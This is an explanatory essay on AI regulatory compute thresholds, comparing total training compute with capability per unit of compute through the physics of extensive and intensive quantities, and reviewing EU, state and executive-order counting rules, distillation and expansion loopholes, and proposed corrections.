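# Total compute or capability per unit of compute: what should AI regulatory thresholds measure?

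## Extensive and intensive quantities, and what an AI compute threshold is

An AI compute threshold is a rule that places legal duties on an AI model, or on the company developing it, once the computation used to build the model exceeds a fixed amount. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and requires their developers to publish certain information about them. The legislators were worried about what such a model might do, such as give expert help to someone making a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, but they defined the threshold by the number of operations used in training.

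Physicists call mass an extensive quantity and temperature an intensive one. If you cut a brass block in half, each piece has half the mass but the same temperature. The difference matters when drafting a limit because cutting the block can bring each piece under a limit on mass but not under a limit on temperature. Most AI rules limit a total, such as 10^26 operations. The obvious alternative is to limit a ratio, such as capability per unit of compute, and the case for doing so draws heavily on the physical idea of density. How much of that idea applies to AI depends on conditions that physics textbooks state but that are easy to overlook outside physics.

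### The two-copies test

The usual way to tell the two kinds of quantity apart is to put a second, identical copy beside the first and see what happens to the number. Redlich (1969), in *Intensive and Extensive Properties*, takes the test from a 1923 textbook by the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall, whose examples were two one-kilogram brass weights and two similar balloons of hydrogen. The pair has twice the mass, volume and internal energy of one. Its temperature, pressure and density are those of one. Write S for a system, kS for k identical copies of it taken together, and X for the quantity:

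- extensive: X(kS) = k · X(S)
- intensive: X(kS) = X(S)

Some quantities, such as temperature, do not add when systems are combined, though a beginner may try to add them. LibreTexts' *Extensive and Intensive Variables* gives the example of two flasks of liquid at 298 kelvin, whose combined temperature is not 596 kelvin.

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical vocabulary, uses a different definition. Its compendium entry *extensive quantity* (2025) requires a magnitude that is "additive for subsystems", meaning that the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts, X(A + B) = X(A) + X(B), whether or not A and B are alike. Any quantity that is additive in this sense passes the two-copies test, because two copies are two identical parts. But a quantity can pass the test without being additive, as the alcohol and water example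 below shows.

Dividing one extensive quantity by another gives an intensive one. With M for mass and V for volume,

M(kS) / V(kS) = k · M(S) / k · V(S) = M(S) / V(S)

and the k cancels. A litre of water has a mass of about one kilogram, two litres have two kilograms, and the density is one kilogram per litre both times. The cancelling needs a k on top as well as a k underneath. Divide temperature by mass and there is nothing on top to cancel, so the quotient halves when the second copy arrives, although "kelvins per kilogram" looks as much like a density as anything else with a "per" in it. Anyone who divides an AI model's capability by the compute spent on it has to check the numerator in the same way.

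LibreTexts' *The System, Surroundings, and Boundary*, a chapter from Howard DeVoe's thermodynamics textbook, adds the further condition that both quantities must refer to a homogeneous region. A kilogram of brass and a litre of water together have a mass of two kilograms and a volume of about 1.12 litres. Dividing mass by volume gives an average of roughly 1.8 kilograms per litre, which is the density of neither the brass nor the water. Adding more water lowers this average without changing the brass. DeVoe also lets whoever is doing the calculation choose the "system", provided that they know exactly what they have chosen. In AI, the system could be, for example, a single model, a training run or everything a company computes in a year.

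In 1898 the German mathematician Georg Helm used "extensities" and "intensities" for the two factors that multiply to give work, such as the volume a gas gains and the pressure it pushes against. Richard Tolman, an American physicist and chemist who apparently did not know of Helm's usage, introduced "extensive" and "intensive" in the modern sense in 1917. Redlich complains that later authors conflated the two schemes, and uses a pair of battery cells to show why they should not have. Wired in parallel, the pair delivers twice the charge of one cell at the same voltage, while in series it delivers twice the voltage with the charge of one. Which quantity is extensive depends on how the cells are connected, so a statement that something "adds up" is incomplete unless it includes how the parts are joined.

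### Where the scheme gives out

Many well-defined quantities belong to neither class. Redlich's example is the square root of a volume, which grows by a factor of about 1.41 when the volume doubles. The square root of a mass and one divided by a volume are other examples. Definitions differ on surface area. Redlich counts it as extensive. LibreTexts counts it as extensive if the word means only "additive", but not under a narrower definition, preferred by some authors, that also requires the quantity to grow in proportion to the amount of material. Two cubes side by side have twice the surface area of one, but melting them into a single larger cube leaves only 1.59 times the surface area of one.

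| Quantity | Value for two identical copies, where one copy = 1 |
|---|---|
| Mass, volume | 2 |
| Temperature, density | 1 |
| Square root of mass or of volume | 1.41 |
| One divided by volume | 0.5 |
| Surface area, copies side by side | 2 |
| Surface area, copies melted into one body of the same shape | 1.59 |

Physicists keep to extensive and intensive quantities for convenience. In Redlich's view, they could rewrite thermodynamics by replacing volume with its square root, which is neither extensive nor intensive, and the result would be clumsy but correct. In other fields too, showing that a quantity is not extensive does not show that it is intensive, because many quantities are neither.

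Additivity can also fail because the parts affect one another. In Harvard's lecture demonstration *Mixing Ethanol and Water*, 250 millilitres of water and 250 of pure ethanol are poured into one cylinder. The mixture warms by about 8°C and fills 480 millilitres, not 500. James Madison University describes a smaller version in which 50 millilitres of each make about 97, and attributes the contraction to ethanol, which probably breaks up loose ice-like structures in the water. The masses still add exactly. Volume still passes the two-copies test, since doubling the number of every kind of particle in a mixture doubles its volume. Lecture notes at Kiel University use this fact to derive the contribution of each ingredient. The volume of a mixture is therefore extensive, even though the volumes of unlike liquids do not sum to it, because what a given amount of water contributes depends on what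 is already in the cylinder. Redlich regards interaction between parts as foreign to the definition of an extensive quantity. That is reasonable for identical copies side by side, but it is less helpful for adding unlike things, which is what people usually need to do in practice.

Work and heat are also awkward because they describe what was done to a system, not the state it is in. Physicists call them process quantities. For example, someone can warm a cup of water by ten degrees over a flame or by stirring it hard for long enough. The water ends up in the same state either way, with the same increase in internal energy, but the flame adds that energy as heat and the stirring adds it as work. Nobody can tell which happened by taking the water's temperature afterwards. In general, two routes between the same two states can involve different amounts of heat and work but produce the same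 change in internal energy (CSU East Bay teaching notes).

Process quantities can still add up. Two cups need twice as much heat as one, and heat delivered in the morning adds to heat delivered in the afternoon. The total describes the cup's history rather than a property the cup has now, such as its mass. A count of the operations a developer performed in training a model likewise describes the model's history, so it is more like work than mass.

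### Models, training and compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights (the California Legislature uses "weights"), arranged in a fixed pattern called the architecture. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the developer's software splits a huge body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how far off these predictions are, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

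Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks have rated as good. Rules and commentators differ on whether the total should include the operations in these later stages, as it does in California.

Someone who wants a computer program written cares about a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and has little interest in how low its loss is. The usual evidence of capability is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred programming problems marked right or wrong.

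The argument for regulating by compute links training compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. The other two links are less regular. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a benchmark score may appear to jump while the loss falls smoothly, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these the trend reversed with further scaling. Risk also depends on factors other than capability, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals, banks or power companies would cope with an attack. Because none of these links is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still recommend it as a first filter,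 mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures hardware speed. In Heim and Koessler's worked example, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 chips running for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. Using prices they call optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would have cost about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments. The largest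 training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary.

Hardware speed, measured in FLOP/s, is extensive over chips, although "per second" makes it look like a density and therefore intensive. Two identical chips running side by side perform twice as many operations in the same second as one chip does. Only the speed *per chip* stays the same as the cluster grows. Running one chip for two weeks instead of one doubles the FLOP but leaves the FLOP/s unchanged, just as leaving a heater on for longer uses more energy at the same power. A legal threshold in FLOP applies to the training of a model, while one in FLOP/s applies to a cluster of machines, whatever its owner runs on them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, contained one of each.

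### What crossing a threshold triggers

Thresholds also differ in what they require of developers who cross them. A developer above a reporting threshold must disclose certain information to the public or an authority, but does not need permission to proceed. California's is a reporting threshold. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer above a licensing threshold needs an authority's approval before it trains or releases the model.

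How good the measure has to be depends on which of these duties it triggers. If a harmless model exceeds a reporting threshold, the developer loses some time on paperwork. If the same model exceeds a licensing threshold, the public may wait months for a useful product or never get it, and the developer has good reason to look for a way to stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that, as a general rule, crude proxies should trigger light and provisional duties, while burdensome or final duties should depend on a measure closer to the risk, such as a test of what the model can do. They add that a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

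This leaves open whether the number should be a total or a ratio, and regulators in older fields have used both. Heim and Koessler mention one of each, both used as first filters. The European Union's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. That number is a total, though not perfectly additive, since two platforms may share users. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Concentration is a ratio, and in well-mixed water it is the same in a bucketful as in the whole lake.

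## What training-compute thresholds count, and what it adds up over

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for training one model, and three US states set the same kind of threshold at 10^26. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that has since been revoked, set thresholds for cluster speed as well as training totals.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What counts | The "system" |
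|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, non-public synthetic data | One model, from pre-training onwards |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | One model |
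| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | One model |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Enacted July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | One model |
| Executive Order 14110, models in general | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Training, with no rule on fine-tuning | One model |
| Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Training, with no rule on fine-tuning | One model |
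| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 | Theoretical maximum speed | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the California Legislature's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the enacted Illinois law in the same terms. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the law's starting date, which is the same as New York's.

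New York's law originally used a different definition. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. A separate clause covered smaller models derived from such models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both the cost condition and the derived-model clause. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she wanted the law to match California's.

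The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, although its provider can contest this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also treat a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model generating language, images or video is "general-purpose" and comes under this part of the Act. For the lower figure, providers count only operations that directly update the parameters, but for the higher one they count nearly all compute that makes the model more capable, so the same model can have two different totals.

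### What belongs to one total

A training run's total compute is the sum over all its steps and chips. The European Commission allows providers to estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator with 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. If each chip is rated at 300 trillion FLOP/s and achieves half of that, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. The result is the same whether 200 chips ran for 1,000 hours or 1,000 chips ran for 200. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

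Successive runs add up in the same way if the law treats them as work on one model. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and that anything the provider does to it later, even after release, is part of the same model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later updates it twice with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. The second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. The state laws have a similar effect because they include "material modifications" to an earlier model, though they do not define that phrase.

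A threshold could also add up the compute of all the models a company trains, but the state statutes count each model separately. A company that trains five models with 4 × 10^25 operations each has performed 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the state threshold, but has no frontier model. A competitor that trains one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations has a frontier model after little more than half as much computation. The legislatures presumably stopped at the model because they expected a dangerous capability to reside in a single model. They chose differently for revenue. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the California Legislature adds up the revenue of all companies under common control.

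New York's original law came closer to adding up compute across a company. According to Cooley, it applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The amended law replaced this with the revenue test.

It also matters whose operations count. California defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the frontier model to meet the 10^26 specification. If a company takes another developer's model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more, the total for the resulting model is well above the threshold. On a plain reading, however, the second company is not a frontier developer, because it performed less than one percent of those operations itself. The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

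Because speed adds up over chips, the executive order's cluster limit had to specify which chips form one cluster. The order required the machines to be in the same data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. As with Redlich's battery cells, the total therefore depends on how the units are connected. Two halls in one data centre, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would exceed the limit only if such a network joined them into one cluster.

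A cluster's rated speed also depends on the number format. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at nearly 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote. The chip is typically twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The cluster that the AI company xAI built in Memphis reached 100,000 of these chips in July 2024, which is almost exactly 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and double that with 8-bit numbers. Training totals under the EU guidelines avoid this problem because providers count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

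Developers sometimes build one model out of several, so even a rule that counts compute per model must specify which compute to add. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, all just under the EU threshold. If the developer only sends each question to whichever model is best suited to answer it, Erben and colleagues would keep the ten totals separate, because no parameters have changed. The developer might instead combine the ten into a "mixture of experts", a single model in which only some parts are active for any given token. They recommend counting only the largest contribution in this case, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

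In its guidelines, the Commission instead tells providers to include the compute that went into any weights they combine or start from, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the ten models, well above the threshold. The figure is ten times larger if the regulator takes the sum rather than the maximum. Erben and colleagues do recommend adding when a developer averages the weights of several variants of one model, but they count the shared starting model only once. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and two variants each took another 10^24, the total would be 10^25. Counting the base twice would give 1.8 × 10^25, more compute than the developer used.

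### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No explicit rule |
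| Training the "teacher" model used in distillation | Need not count | No explicit rule |
| Training reward models | Need not count | No explicit rule |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No explicit rule |

Fine-tuning used to add little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or one percent of pre-training compute. For R1, a 2025 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, they estimate that the stages after pre-training took roughly 20 percent of the compute. A count that left out these stages would therefore miss a growing share of the compute.

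In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from, which can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A developer who counted only the learning would leave out more than 99 percent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include the search because its results depend on the current state of the model and are of little use for training another one. The EU principle of counting all compute that contributes to capability would also include it. The state laws mention reinforcement learning but don't specify whether this includes generating the attempts.

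Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces and a developer then uses for training. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the operations used to generate it, since nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. Read literally, this exception might let a developer lower a model's official total by publishing the synthetic data it used to train the model.

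Erben and colleagues would generally leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that synthetic data resembles text written by people, which a developer can use for many models, and that generating it does not update any parameters. They acknowledge that the AI Act's own explanatory text nonetheless lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. Their rule is easier to apply, but a developer could then shift a large share of its compute into preparing data without raising the counted total.

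The resulting numbers are approximate. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP may really be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues compared chip-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This imprecision is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it matters to a developer close to one of them.

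### From parameters and tokens to operations

A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model, before any chip has run. For the most common kind of language model the formula is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to lower the loss. This takes about twice as much work, or 4N. Together they come to 6N operations per token, and the developer repeats them for D tokens.

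The formula omits some operations that depend on the length of the texts, but usually not many. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, about seven percent more. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters active for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. If only 50 billion are active for each token, training on the same number of tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and state thresholds.

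To turn a threshold into a model size, one has to assume something about D. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

C ≈ 6 · N · 20N = 120 · N²

and therefore N ≈ √(C / 120). For C = 10^26 this is about 913 billion parameters, and 20 times as many tokens is about 18 trillion. For the EU's 10^25 it is 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The EU threshold is ten times lower, but the model that just reaches it is only about three times smaller.

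Training compute adds up across the work a developer does, but it is not proportional to the size of the resulting model. Because N is squared, doubling the number of parameters quadruples the compute. Two separate models with 913 billion parameters each take 2 × 10^26 operations to train together, while one model with twice as many parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, takes 4 × 10^26.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a convention. Developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, and at that ratio 10^26 operations correspond to about 660 billion parameters, not 913 billion. The ratios in the Commission's own examples are much higher. It chose its threshold of 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters, which implies some 17 trillion tokens. At 20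 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 29 billion parameters. One of the models the Commission examined has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

### Training compute as a process quantity

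Training compute is a process quantity, like heat or work. The number of parameters is not, since anyone holding the weights can count them.

Compute passes the two-copies test if the system is a training run, but may fail it if the system is a finished model. Suppose a company has a model that took C operations to train, and now has a second, identical model. If the company repeated the whole training run to get the second one, the pair took 2C operations. If it copied the file, which requires no training, the pair took C. The models have the same weights and capabilities either way. By contrast, a pair of one-kilogram brass blocks has a mass of two kilograms however their owner got them.

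The same model can be trained with different amounts of compute. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the work per token by a third, from 6N to 8N operations, and produce the same weights apart from small rounding differences. The European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of the total. That is sensible, because recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. The total counted under the law can therefore be lower than the number of operations the chips performed.

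Under the rules on synthetic data, two models with the same weights can similarly have different legal compute totals, even when their training was identical. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same synthetic text, in the same order. The developer that generated the text privately must count the compute used to generate it, while the one that downloaded it from a public website need not.

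An inspector who has only the weights therefore cannot determine whether a model is above a threshold. The inspector needs records such as chip-hours, energy use or the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing several of these records with one another, and also inferring compute from benchmark scores. The second method is a weaker check because it assumes the relation between compute and capability that the threshold relies on, so a model trained efficiently would appear to have used more compute than its developer reported.

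Cumulative training compute can also only go up. If a developer trains a model further so that it refuses dangerous requests or loses knowledge about pathogens, its training compute rises even though it becomes less hazardous. Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from training that improves the model and some of it does both. Their advice seems right for a reporting threshold, but a developer with a model just below a licensing threshold would have a reason to skip the extra safety training.

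### Capability inherited from another model

A model's training-compute total depends on where in its development history the count begins. In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student is usually smaller, and it acquires part of the teacher's capability with a fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. The EU guidelines count the operations the teacher performs to generate non-public training data, but not those used to train the teacher.

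An example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a developer trained a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data for a student model with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student on it takes another 3 × 10^24. The student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, although all its training data came from a model trained with nearly five times the threshold. If the developer discarded half of the teacher's output and had to generate twice as much, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the student would be covered.

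Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would close this gap but would count the same work repeatedly. A developer who distils one teacher into ten students would report the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP eleven times, once for the teacher and once for each student. The figures for individual models would then add up to more than the compute the developer used. It is also unclear how much of the teacher's compute a student inherits. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to measure how compute put into a helper model improves the data that the main model learns from.

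*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how much compute developers can save by reusing a model. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. In reinforcement learning, a program that learned from already trained teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from such cases that reusing a model can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten.

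That figure is best read as a rough upper estimate. Some of the examples compare the sizes of student and teacher, but the ratio of sizes is not always the ratio of compute. A model a tenth the size takes a tenth of the compute if the number of training tokens is fixed, but a hundredth if it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Other examples compare a student with a teacher that may still be better. A regulator needs to know how much compute an equally good model would have taken without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos include one comparison of this kind, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a saving of a factor of 2.5.

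Model expansion is another way of reusing earlier work. A developer places the trained parameters of a small model inside a larger one, adds new, untrained parameters, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because some of its parameters are already trained. Published savings range from 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method. In one experiment, expanded models matched the performance of models trained from scratch with about half the compute, and training the small model had taken one percent of the total.

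The counting rules handle expansion better than distillation, because the small model's weights become part of the large one. The Commission explicitly counts the compute used to train the weights a provider starts from. Under the state laws, expansion is probably a material modification of a preceding model. A developer therefore can't cross the threshold in two steps and count only the second. But expansion can still keep a developer below the state threshold by saving compute, even with a complete count, if it takes 6 × 10^25 operations to reach a capability that would otherwise have taken 1.2 × 10^26.

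Laws also differ in when they start to apply, which matters if a teacher model is never released. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student below it. The EU definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so it might not cover the teacher. California's law is harder to avoid, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the state's threshold. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company need not publish a transparency report for it.

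### Proposed corrections to the count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a remedy for each of these gaps. They aimed several of their proposals at Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, but the reasoning applies equally to a state threshold of 10^26.

They would have developers add fine-tuning compute to the total only if it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They derive this from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, treating loss as proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Since measured losses vary by about one percent by chance, they look for a two percent improvement to be reasonably sure it is real. That requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

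The calculation treats fine-tuning as additional pre-training, but fine-tuning for a particular skill can improve that skill much more for the same compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning with about two percent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with one percent or less. A minimum also creates a new cutoff, below which fine-tuning isn't counted. A model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and another 14 percent of fine-tuning has used 1.08 × 10^26 in total, but its official count would remain 9.5 × 10^25. The three state legislatures avoided this by counting all fine-tuning that a developer applies.

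For distillation and related methods, Pistillo and Villalobos offer two alternatives. The first is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own total. New York's original law did roughly this. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the definition included smaller models that a developer had trained with a frontier model or its output to obtain similar capabilities. The amendments removed this clause. The second alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, which would also cover students whose teachers were below the ordinary threshold.

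The first is easier to defend because it requires no estimate of the saving. But it does require knowing which model was the teacher, which is difficult when a developer has trained on text from a competitor's model. The second needs a legal definition of reuse. The public internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new language model has learned something from an older one, so a loose definition would apply the lower threshold to nearly every developer.

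For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold, to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. A cautious regulator who assumed the largest published saving could lower it to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. With these adjustments, the regulator estimates the compute a developer would have needed without the shortcut, rather than counting the compute it used. The accuracy of that estimate depends on experiments from 2024 or earlier, many of which involved models trained with thousands of times less compute than today's thresholds.

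Their last proposal concerns inference, the use of a model after training. A developer can get better results without further training by having a model generate many answers and selecting the best, or by letting it work longer on each one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on a request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run this way would count as 10^26.

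The total would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as how the developer trained it. The same weights could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another, and a customer who downloaded them could cross it without the developer's knowledge. Pistillo and Villalobos note that such heavy use could be uneconomical for developers, in which case the gap may matter less. They see a harder problem in mathematics and programming, where more inference can make up for training with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A regulator would have to watch the hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^23 operations.

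## Why capability does not add up

Ten training runs of 10^25 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^26. But the ten resulting models don't necessarily have as much capability combined as the one large model, or ten times as much as one of the small ones. To add up capabilities, a regulator would need a scale that makes addition meaningful, and a theory of measurement more than a century old sets out what such a scale requires.

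### What addition requires

The theory goes back to work by Hermann von Helmholtz, Otto Hölder and Norman Campbell between 1887 and 1920. They showed that an additive scale needs a way to order objects and a way to join them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. A balance provides both for weight. Putting two stones on opposite pans shows which is heavier, and putting them on the same pan joins them. If one stone balances three equal brass weights and the other five, the two together balance eight.

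David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave the standard modern version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Write a ∘ b for a and b joined together. Under certain conditions there is a scale φ on which

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

and the only thing left to choose is the unit, such as grams or ounces. For weights, the main conditions are:

- The balance puts all objects in a consistent order.
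- It makes no difference how the objects on a pan are grouped.
- Adding the same object to both pans never changes which side is heavier.
- Enough copies of a light object outweigh any heavy one.

Objects can be joined in ways other than placing them together in a pan. Campbell's example was electrical resistance, which adds when resistors are in series. Two equal resistors in parallel have half the resistance of one, so how they are connected matters, as it did for Redlich's battery cells. For AI models, "joining" could mean running several copies and keeping an answer that passes a check, letting them vote, averaging their weights, or having them work as a team.

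### Repeated attempts with a reliable check

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect check recognises a correct answer. A group of k copies fails only if every copy fails, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success of one copy | Two copies | Ten copies | Two copies relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
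| 1% | 1.99% | 9.6% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, running a second copy nearly doubles the chance of success, so success looks like an extensive quantity. It looks intensive when the model is almost certain to succeed, because a second copy changes little, and between these extremes it is neither.

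For a single problem, the capabilities of copies of a model can be added after a change of scale. If each copy independently solves the problem with probability p, the copies' probabilities of failure multiply, so the logarithms of those probabilities add. On the scale φ = −ln(1 − p), two copies therefore have exactly twice the value of one. This doesn't work for the average score on a benchmark with many problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 percent with one attempt per problem, but with two attempts the first reaches 75 percent and the second stays at 50. Since the same average score can lead to different results, no rescaling of it can be additive.

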